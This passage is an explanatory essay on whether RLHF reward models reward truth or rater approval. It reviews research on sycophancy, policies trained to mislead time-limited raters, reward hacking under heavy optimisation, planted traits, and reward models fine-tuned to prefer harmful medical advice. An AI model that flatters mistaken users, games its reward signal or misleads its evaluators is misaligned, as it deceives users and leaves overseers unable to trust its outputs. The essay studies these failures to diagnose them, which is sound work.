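The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students. If leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to each of the 80 percent who don't need it and −20 points to each of the others, the average effect is a loss of 3.2 points, but the comparisons still favour leaving it out by four to one.

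Raters may even have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the vitamin example, the raters who judge by truth can make the accurate answer rank first by claiming to prefer the promised cure to the slight exaggeration. The exaggeration's average then falls to 40 percent and the promised cure's rises to 50, while the accurate answer stays at 60. These raters' choices no longer reflect what they believe or approve of, which is a problem for both the belief view and the view that instructions fix the rated property.

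Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each output. They tested this on data in which some raters had compared answers on helpfulness and honesty, and others on harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without being given information about it. Penalising outputs with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A wide range shows that raters disagree, but it doesn't determine whose criterion should be used.

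### High accuracy with the wrong features

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when its raters make no mistakes and share one criterion. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements. They fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a policy on its scores, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

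| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain the failures, because the reward models gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones. In the feeding task, the reward model had learned to favour a lower signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, where a lower signed distance means the spoon is closer. But the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

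In this task, the discordant pairs are those that involve movements behind the head, and the data contained few of them. The test set came from the same kind of movements as the training set, so it couldn't reveal the error either. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading input.

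Label errors made the policies worse, but validation accuracy did not always reveal the harm. Some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. Hiding relevant information from the reward model did more damage. When the reward model could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97 percent to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99 percent of the time when trained on the true reward.

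Better coverage does not always solve the problem, because a reward can be identifiable in principle and still be hard for a particular network to learn. Training on the scratching task still failed when Tien and colleagues used more data, a larger network, perfect labels and only relevant inputs. Performance improved sharply once they gave the reward model a direct signal of whether the robot had scratched the itch. The comparisons contained enough information to infer this from simpler measurements, but the network had not done so.

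These were small networks controlling simulated robots. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found a related problem in language models, where reward models that were about equally accurate disagreed with each other. The models ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones still disagreed. Policy training increased the disagreement most when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

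Since different reward models might make different mistakes, Eisenstein and colleagues combined them in groups of five. They tried the average score, the median, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and judged the resulting policies with a larger reward model and a separate language model. Groups did better than single reward models. The best groups used language models initially trained with different random seeds, which affect the starting parameters and the sample of text the models learn from.

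The reward models in each group still shared some errors, and the policies exploited them. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. When all five reward models give higher scores for the same irrelevant feature, the average score does too.

Later researchers have developed groups of reward models that need less compute and are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of one network but have several outputs, models whose parameters developers average into one, and models that send each prompt to specialised parts of the network. These methods can reduce errors that arise by chance when training one network. But if most raters wrongly believe that Reno lies east of Los Angeles, every member of a group has learned from their choices, and the members may well agree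 on "east".

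## What ratings follow when truth and approval come apart

Only discordant pairs, such as the two answers about Reno, can show whether ratings follow truth or approval. Researchers have tested raters, reward models and policies on such outputs, and a falsehood can get through at any of these stages. Raters may miss it, a reward model may learn something other than what its raters preferred, and training may lead a policy to produce outputs unlike any the raters saw. Most experiments test only one stage, so a finding about raters does not by itself show how a reward model scores outputs.

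### Confident wording

Some of the earlier experiments studied only human raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. The models are long out of date, but the result is about people. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The people giving overall scores either cared little about factual errors or didn't notice them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

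In a second experiment, the researchers gave the language models a hidden instruction to answer authoritatively or cautiously, or no instruction about style. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of the outputs | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
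|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' order is the reverse of the researchers'. Some of that may be chance, because the sample also covered two styles that varied the complexity of the language, leaving only about 60 outputs per style. Cautious outputs were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap in the last row, where the researchers found errors in about 25% of the assertive outputs and the crowdworkers found them in about 2%.

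These crowdworkers were asked about factual accuracy and instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 per pair of outputs, and their median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical worker spent under three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error. That left little time to look anything up, so their ratings measured something close to plausibility rather than truth.

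Overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise scores, or people may perceive better answers as more assertive.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

Truth and approval also conflict when a user is wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters or agrees with users in such cases. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a source of this behaviour in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI developer Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response,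 holding the others fixed.

Raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choices, though not always the best. They were also more likely to choose a truthful response. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A regression using all 23 features predicted 71.3 percent of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features seem to capture much of what a reward model could learn from that data.

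But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. To distinguish the two in HH-RLHF and two other collections, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The margins below are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

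| Collection | Who rated | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two responses most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Where they differed, the Community Alignment annotators barely favoured agreement and slightly preferred responses that resisted an invalid moral claim. The Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, including with invalid moral claims. One explanation is that these voters were often judging replies to their own claims, and people like being told they are right. The collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote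 the responses, so the raters' role may not fully explain the difference.

Higher stakes did not reliably make raters more careful. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin for agreement fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena. Raters favoured agreement more when the user had shown little openness to contradiction.

These margins depend on which claims a language model classified as valid. The model matched human labels on about 92 percent of test items, and two other language models used as graders gave results in the same overall direction. But the invalid claims in the table are about morality and relationships, where validity is easier to dispute than a geographical fact such as Reno's location.

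Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have a good reason to prefer a response that agrees with a user's valid claim, but a reward model trained mostly on such pairs may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is valid. This can happen even if every rater judges well. It is the same problem as with Paris and Oslo, except that the model rewards agreement instead of plausibility.

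### The reward model's own choices

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they compared the model's scores for three responses: a persuasive one that agreed with the user, a truthful one that only corrected the user, and a truthful one that also explained the mistake.

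The reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. But a reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness could mark down a bare correction just for saying so little. Comparing the falsehood with the explained correction is fairer because both responses argue for their claims. In that comparison, the reward model usually scored the truth higher, but in the most difficult group of misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45 percent of the time.

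This comparison favoured the falsehoods because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing responses to each misconception and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest, but had not selected the truthful explanations this way. The 45 percent therefore does not estimate how often the reward model errs in ordinary use.

Crowdworkers also compared the persuasive falsehoods with the explained corrections, with five workers per pair and no internet access. None of them was the user who held the misconception. They generally preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This does not establish that the reward model had learned its raters' weaknesses, because the researchers had graded difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true. A reward model that rated truth using knowledge much like Claude 2's would also do worst on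 the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

In the same project, the researchers also placed a short exchange before each prompt, in which the user asked for truthful responses and the assistant agreed to give them. Selecting responses with the reward model then produced less sycophancy, without any retraining. So the reward model could tell truthful responses from sycophantic ones better than its ordinary scores suggested. This fits the possibility that a reward model represents truth internally while its score predicts what raters will prefer. A rater who had just read a request for the truth would probably give truthfulness more weight.

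Reward models sometimes score a correct answer above a more popular wrong one. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model preferred the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, 2 August 1776, to the popular answer, 4 July. It stopped preferring the correct answer when researchers added a warning to it and praise to the wrong one. But the correct answer was a full sentence and the wrong one only a date, so even the original preference may have had little to do with truth.

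### What selection and training produced

In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses per prompt from a policy that they had prompted to agree with the user's misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the response that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. A perfect selector, which always picks a truthful response if there is one, still picked a sycophantic response about 25 percent of the time, presumably because some sets of responses contained no truthful one. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model ranked a false response above an available truthful one.

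Across all difficulty levels, however, selection with this reward model made the policy less sycophantic, as expected if the model scores truthful responses higher more often than not. It had a similar effect on a policy without the special prompt. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made the policy less likely to give wrong answers that matched the user's stated opinion or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

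Reinforcement learning on the same reward model had a different effect. During this training, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat a user's mistakes about poems and to adjust its feedback on an argument to suit the user. Sharma and colleagues leave explaining the difference to later work. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

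*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after RLHF, policies became more convincing to raters working under a time limit without becoming more correct. To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect reward. The question-answering policy earned reward only for correct answers, and the programming policy only for programs that passed every test.

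With the perfect reward, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so they stayed unconvincing and raters tended to mark themselves unsure. A developer who compared policies by approval alone could easily have rejected the more accurate one.

The comparison is strong evidence that the learned reward did not track correctness closely on the outputs that training produced. It doesn't show why. Raters may have believed falsehoods, or the reward model may have generalised badly from sound judgments.

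In more recent work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced the human rater with a language model. It scored responses by rubrics, written lists of criteria, that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model on each set of scores for 1,000 steps. Models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with rubrics that played the same values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause it. Values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

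A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. When the same researchers put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, with no change to their reward models.

### Searching for high scores

Comparison data mostly cover outputs that a policy produces fairly often. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, even those that were rare at the start. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a policy has three possible outputs. The reward gives 60 percent weight to acceptability, the chance that an output meets the developer's standard, and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature that raters favoured.

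| Output | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

For a developer who wants only truth, acceptability would be the chance that the output is true, and the irrelevant feature might be a confident tone. The least acceptable output earns the highest reward, even though the reward looks reliable on outputs from the starting policy, where its correlation with acceptability is 0.88.

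Suppose the developer uses best-of-N sampling with this reward. The sampler returns C whenever C appears among the N samples, and returns B only when all N samples are B.

| Number of samples | Chance that C wins | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.537 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.403 |

A little selection helps because it mostly replaces B with A. With more samples, C is almost certain to appear. In reinforcement learning, acceptability also rises and then falls as the developer weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the limit, as Gans shows, the policy produces only C and acceptability falls to 0.4. If the reward were acceptability, stronger training would never lower average acceptability.

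Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for such changes. Let r be the score used in training and t any other property of an output, such as whether it is true. In the idealised solution, where training multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr) and rescales, the average of t changes by

Cov(t, e^(βr) / E[e^(βr)]),

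where the covariance and the average E are taken over the starting policy's outputs to one prompt.

When β is small, this is approximately β × Cov(t, r), so training makes outputs more truthful as long as true outputs tend to score higher in ordinary samples. When β is large, e^(βr) is so much greater for the highest-scoring outputs that the result depends almost entirely on whether those few outputs are true. In the example from Gans, the covariance between acceptability and reward is about 0.0097, so training with β = 1 raises acceptability by about 0.01. By β = 121 the gain has disappeared, and stronger training makes acceptability lower than it was before training.

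A test set drawn from ordinary outputs measures the ordinary covariance, which is informative about light training but not about heavy training.

Optimisation can also turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency in a policy. The largest effect of any feature in the regression by Sharma and colleagues is about six percentage points. If a feature raises a response's chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent, it corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, since σ(0.24) ≈ 0.56. If a policy starts out equally likely to produce two responses that differ only in this feature, then after idealised training with β = 10 it produces the favoured response 92 percent of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the small margins in their data weaken the claim that raters teach chatbots to flatter. That is a fair conclusion about the raters, but the margins alone don't show how sycophantic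 a policy trained on the data would become.

The same arithmetic applies to truthfulness, which raters also favoured. If one response is true and the other agrees with a mistaken user, the higher score depends on which feature adds more to the rating. Suppose agreement adds 0.24 and truth adds 0.20. Raters would then choose the agreeing response only 51 percent of the time, but a policy trained with β = 100 would give the agreeing response 98 percent of the time.

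Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from training on a flawed reward depends on the exponential of β times the reward's error, so lighter training (a smaller β) limits the damage. However, they measure loss against a reward that perfectly matches a user's preferences, so a reward model that exactly reproduced users' approval would cause no loss, even if users approved of falsehoods. They also prove that averaging many reward models brings the result closer to this ideal, assuming the models' errors cancel out on average, but errors from raters' shared misconceptions do not.

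### Predicting scores and calling them wrong

The instruction-based version of the truth view allows a reward model to rate truth and still err often, but much of the evidence concerns reward models that this view wouldn't count as rating truth. The annotators for HH-RLHF were told to pick the more helpful response, and their comparisons were part of the training data for the Claude 2 reward model. On the truth view, this reward model was therefore not rating truth alone, and some of its preferences for agreeable falsehoods may have been correct ratings of helpfulness.

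The factual-error marks that crowdworkers made for Hosking and colleagues are a better test, because those workers were asked to judge truth. Nobody trained a reward model on the marks. Under the approval view, a model trained on them would rate assertive outputs as the most accurate, which is probably right. A defender of the truth view could accept this prediction and call the ratings errors, but that doesn't help predict scores.

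Approval predicts scores better than truth does, but the prediction depends on whose approval it is. Chatbot Arena voters and Community Alignment annotators differed by more than 25 points in how far they favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, so a reward model trained on both groups' ratings would match neither group. Truth still affects scores through raters' judgments, because raters usually preferred a well-explained truth to a persuasive falsehood.

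Both views can explain why a reward model prefers the truth when its raters do. An experiment could better distinguish them by using questions that most raters get wrong but the underlying language model, asked directly, gets right. Developers would train a reward model on the raters' choices about other subjects, then have it score the true answer and the popular false one to each of these questions. If the false answers scored higher, the reward model would have learned to predict what raters believe even where it had better information. Higher scores for the true answers would mean it had learned from the raters' choices to prefer answers that most of them would reject, which is hard to explain on the approval view.

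## Finding the features that move the score

Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model scored persuasive falsehoods above bare corrections. The two kinds of response differed in truth, but also in length, warmth and agreement with the user, and any of these could have raised the score. On the causal view, a reward model rates a property if changing only that property in an output changes the score, so the way to test these explanations is to change the properties one at a time. Designers' intentions, raters' beliefs and the history of training matter on this view only through their effect on how the finished model scores outputs.

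### What makes a test a measure of something

Psychologists face the same question about their tests, such as what makes an intelligence test a test of intelligence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Correlation is not enough on this account. This matters for reward models because truth, plausibility, length and citations tend to occur together in ordinary outputs, so a score that responds to only one of them will correlate with all four.

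The definition leaves open how much of the variation the attribute has to cause. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, argues that both extreme answers fail. If any influence is enough, a school test measures the calories in the students' lunches and the air pollution on the day, since both affect the results a little. If the attribute must cause all the variation, hardly any test is valid. An intelligence test, for example, has a limited number of questions, so it misses small differences, and motivation and mood also affect the result.

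Borsboom and colleagues could reply that a test with a weak causal link is valid but poor. Larroulet Philippi finds this reply confusing because people call a test valid in order to approve its use, and whether a test deserves approval depends on the purpose. The Hamilton scale for depression, for example, includes questions about sleep. It may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than another, but in a drug trial, a sleeping pill could improve patients' scores without affecting their depression.

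A reward model whose scores rise with both truth and citations may rank ordinary answers well, but a policy trained on those scores can raise them by adding citations to false answers. Measuring the size of each effect is therefore more useful than just testing whether the model rewards truth.

### Rewriting an output twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute as the average of

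R(x, y with the attribute) − R(x, y without it),

where x is the prompt, R is the score, and the two versions of the output y are otherwise identical. Researchers seldom have such pairs. If they simply compare the average scores of outputs with and without the attribute, they also count the effect of whatever accompanies it. In a collection of film reviews where the negative ones contain more typos, a dislike of typos would look like a dislike of negative reviews.

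A language model can produce the missing version by rewriting each output, but it also changes other things. GPT-4o, the rewriter in this project, corrected typos without being asked. Reber and colleagues therefore have it rewrite each rewrite to reverse the intended change, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

To check the method, the researchers added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much the initial vowel affected the score. The true effect should be about zero. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, fixing the typos along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. It then rewrote that version to begin with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel seem to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an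 effect of zero. As they added more typos, the estimates from simple averages and from single rewrites moved further from zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

On several leading reward models too, simple averages made length, complexity and helpfulness look much more influential than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the well-known bias towards long answers may be an artefact of how researchers measured it. A small real effect could still produce very long answers, because heavy training can turn a slight difference in score into a strong tendency in the policy.

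The proof that the double rewrite works relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful when the attribute is truth. A rewriter that makes a true answer false will often also make it less plausible, then restore the plausibility when it makes the answer true again. This change reverses with the direction of the rewrite, so it doesn't cancel, and a reward model that rated only plausibility would appear to rate truth.

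There is also some reason to doubt the second assumption. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models extra information about each response's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and about whether it refused the request. They report that single features had weak effects but combinations influenced what the models learned. If length helps a useful answer and hurts a refusal, the average effect of length won't accurately describe either case.

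### Estimating many effects at once

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects of many features from existing outputs. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training might reward the other 17, such as eloquence and positive tone, by accident. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score, holding the prompt and the other labelled features fixed. They call this number the feature's imprint.

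They compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier one was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both models' scores spanned about 14 points, so the change is substantial. It is also in the direction HH-RLHF's designers wanted.

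Even so, the later model gave the rejected response a higher score in 26 percent of the pairs. Some of these may be the raters' mistakes. Where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, it agreed with the raters on 86 percent of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the raters did, but on 34 percent of the pairs that both ranked the other way. The language models may have judged these pairs better than the raters, or they may share a standard for harmlessness that differs from the raters'. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73 percent of all pairs, so many of the disagreements may also be near-ties.

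An imprint is a causal effect only if no unlabelled feature accompanies the labelled one. If harmless responses were also better punctuated, and nobody had labelled punctuation, part of the 2.09 imprint would be due to punctuation. Revel and colleagues partly addressed this by having a small language model reword one percent of the pairs without changing their meaning. The later reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74 to 71 percent. Among the features they tracked, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred response became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other response rose by 13 percent.

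### Features inside the reward model

Researchers can also intervene on a reward model's internal activity. At each stage of processing, this activity is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and a single concept usually involves many of the numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns the list, h, into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of the original, ĥ. Its training minimises

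‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many or large entries. People can often recognise what a single entry in z, called a feature, responds to. A researcher can then set a feature to zero, rebuild the list, let the reward model finish its calculation and see whether the score changes.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries to find the features responsible for unreliable preferences. The researchers found the words in each response that the score was most sensitive to, then had GPT-4o repeatedly replace them with near-synonyms until the reward model reversed its preference. In one example, a user feels better when drunk. The reward model first preferred a reply that suggested deep breathing, but after the rewording it preferred one that expressed pleasure at the user's enjoyment of alcohol. Since the advice in each reply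 stayed the same, the wording must have moved the scores.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* next identified the features that were more active in altered responses than in the originals. Suppressing those with the largest increases substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences without retraining. This is causal evidence that these features, at least as a group, contributed to the reversals.

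After finding a feature that moves the score, a researcher still has to identify what it represents, usually by looking at the texts on which it is active. This is difficult when properties of those texts are correlated. A feature that is active on true statements may respond to their truth or to their familiarity, and setting it to zero could lower the scores of familiar true answers in either case.

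### Reading the comparison data in advance

Comparison data contain clues about what a reward model will prefer, even before the model is trained. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to compare the preferred responses in a dataset with the rejected ones. A statistical test picks out the features that differ between the two groups, and each one suggests a hypothesis about what training will reward.

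They model the reward as the sum of log cᵢ over all concepts, where cᵢ is a classifier's score for how far an output expresses concept i, such as cheerfulness. If two responses differ only in cheerfulness, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, their rewards differ by log 2, or 0.69, so idealised training with β = 1 doubles the first response's probability relative to the second. The sum assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, but truth and plausibility aren't. If raters mostly prefer answers that are both true and plausible, features for truth and features for plausibility will both differ between the groups, and the test can't show which the reward model will use.

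The method can reveal effects that a developer did not intend. Bhalla and colleagues applied it to Dolci, a widely used public collection of comparisons, and found that training on Dolci made a model easier to jailbreak. They also planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in training data by rewriting the example answers to 5 percent of prompts and, for 5 percent of the comparison prompts, making the preferred response show the trait and the rejected one neutral. The trained model picked up the traits. Subtracting a multiple of the trait's feature score from the reward made each trait much less common, as did several other methods. Deleting individual words from the data was less reliable for broad traits.

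Because the researchers planted the traits, this is good evidence that a concept in the data can cause a behaviour. But they trained the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward models trained on the same data differed in whether they preferred "Love" or "Freedom", so the concepts in the data do not determine the scores on their own.

### How far a preference for harm spreads

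Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how broadly a reward model generalizes from a narrow set of comparisons. They took two strong public reward models and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of responses about medicine or personal finance, in which the preferred response gave plausible but harmful advice. In one pair, a two-year-old has just had a first seizure with a fever. The harmful response says the emergency department is usually unnecessary, and the sound one says a doctor must see her that day.

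The researchers tried to keep other differences out of the pairs. They matched the responses for length and hedging. The users stated no beliefs or plans, so a response couldn't gain by agreeing with them. Half the harmful responses recommended a dangerous action, and the other half recommended leaving out something necessary. As a control, they trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was preferred.

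The table gives the percentage of new pairs in which the reward model built on Llama scored the harmful response higher.

| Test pairs | Before | After politeness training | After harmful medical pairs | After harmful financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in eight fields | 0 | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Eight open-ended questions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 36.9 |
| The open-ended question about a husband | 0 | 0 | 69 | 90 |
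| The open-ended question about historical figures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The preference spread almost completely to advice on law, careers, sport and other subjects absent from the training pairs, but only partly to open-ended questions. On the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, accuracy fell from 96.3 percent to 85.3 percent after training on the medical pairs and to 89.8 percent after training on the financial ones, so the models still usually preferred the safe answer. Puri and Prakash conclude that what the models learned "appears narrower than harmfulness in general".

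A thousand pairs about medicine are consistent with a preference for harmful medical advice, for harmful advice in general, or for harm of any kind. The reward model learned something between the last two. It did not simply learn to prefer falsehoods, although some harmful responses contained them. One advised a new employee to give up an employer's pension contribution, based on a calculation that was wrong by about a factor of ten. If the model had learned to prefer falsehoods, accuracy on factual questions should have collapsed, but it fell only from 84.4 percent to 76.7 and 77.8 percent.

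The property behind the scores may therefore have no ordinary name, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested for language models. It can also extend well beyond the subject of the training data. A developer who trains a reward model on checked answers about medicine has some reason to hope it will prefer true answers about law, but would have to test this separately on each kind of question. The evidence comes from two reward models by one developer, mostly with one run per setting, and language models wrote all the pairs.

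The politeness control also shows why effect sizes are hard to compare between models. Before the extra training, sound advice outscored harmful advice by 37 points on average, and afterwards by 3. Most of the rankings stayed the same, so an accuracy test would show little of this change. But the politeness training also compressed the scores on other kinds of question, so a gap of the same number of points represents a larger difference. Reber and colleagues partly correct for this by expressing their effects relative to the spread of the scores.

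### Changing one date

A small edit avoids many of the difficulties of rewriting. For example, changing the year in "The Titanic sank in 1912" to 1915 makes the answer false but leaves almost everything else the same. If the score falls, the reward model seems to be sensitive to truth.

Part of the fall might come from the year itself, because a reward model could score any sentence containing "1912" slightly higher. To control for this, researchers can make the opposite edit, from 1915 to 1912, in an answer about the Lusitania, which sank in 1915. In an invented example, the correct year beats the wrong one by 1.4 points for the Titanic and by 0.4 points for the Lusitania. A fixed bonus of 0.5 for "1912" would add 0.5 to the first gap and subtract 0.5 from the second, so it cancels in the average of 0.9. Any constant that the reward model adds to all answers to a given prompt cancels too.

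The remaining 0.9 still may not reflect truth. "Titanic" and "1912" probably appear together many thousands of times in the underlying language model's training data. A reward model would produce the same gap if it scored answers by familiarity, or by how true they look to a rater who remembers the date.

Cases where common belief is false can separate these explanations. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes two such cases, the date the Declaration of Independence was signed and the state that grows the most peaches, but both compare a full sentence giving the correct answer with a bare wrong answer. In the peach example, the sentence names California and the wrong answer is the single word "Georgia". A fair test would use the same sentence twice and change only the date or the state.

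The table shows what should happen to the score of a true answer after an edit makes it false.

| Edit | If the score tracks truth | If it tracks familiarity | If it tracks plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic sank in 1912 → 1915 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Declaration signed on 2 August → 4 July | Falls | Probably rises | Rises |
| Reno lies west → east of Los Angeles | Falls | Unclear | Rises |
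| Titanic sank three → five years before the Lusitania | Falls | Changes little | Changes little |

Familiarity gives no clear prediction about Reno. People who write about its position often do so because the true answer is surprising, so "west" may be the more common answer in the training text even though most people would say "east". Researchers who want to rule out familiarity therefore have to measure it, for instance by counting how often each version occurs in a large collection of text.

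The last edit avoids the problem in another way. Few people have written down the number of years between the two sinkings, and a hurried rater is unlikely to know it. If a reward model consistently scored such true statements higher, it would have to be combining facts. That would be much better evidence of sensitivity to truth than a higher score for the Titanic's correct date. If the score didn't change, the reward model might be insensitive to truth or might not have worked out the answer. Asking the underlying language model for the number of years would help distinguish these possibilities.

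### Where the causal criterion runs out

An effect measured on one set of outputs may not hold on another. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature only while the mercury is liquid, as Larroulet Philippi points out, and a reward model may respond to truth only on the kinds of answer it was trained on. Effects can also differ by direction. Reber and colleagues note that making unhelpful responses helpful may change the score by a different amount than making helpful ones unhelpful. The outputs that matter most to a developer about to train a policy are those the trained policy will produce, which don't exist yet.

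Some properties can't change without changing others. A more helpful response, for example, usually also differs in length or content. Even politeness was hard to isolate in the control pairs, because the politer responses also tended to be less specific. One recommended water and rest for headaches but left out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, which the other response named as possible causes. The measured effect of politeness in that experiment is therefore partly an effect of omitting details.

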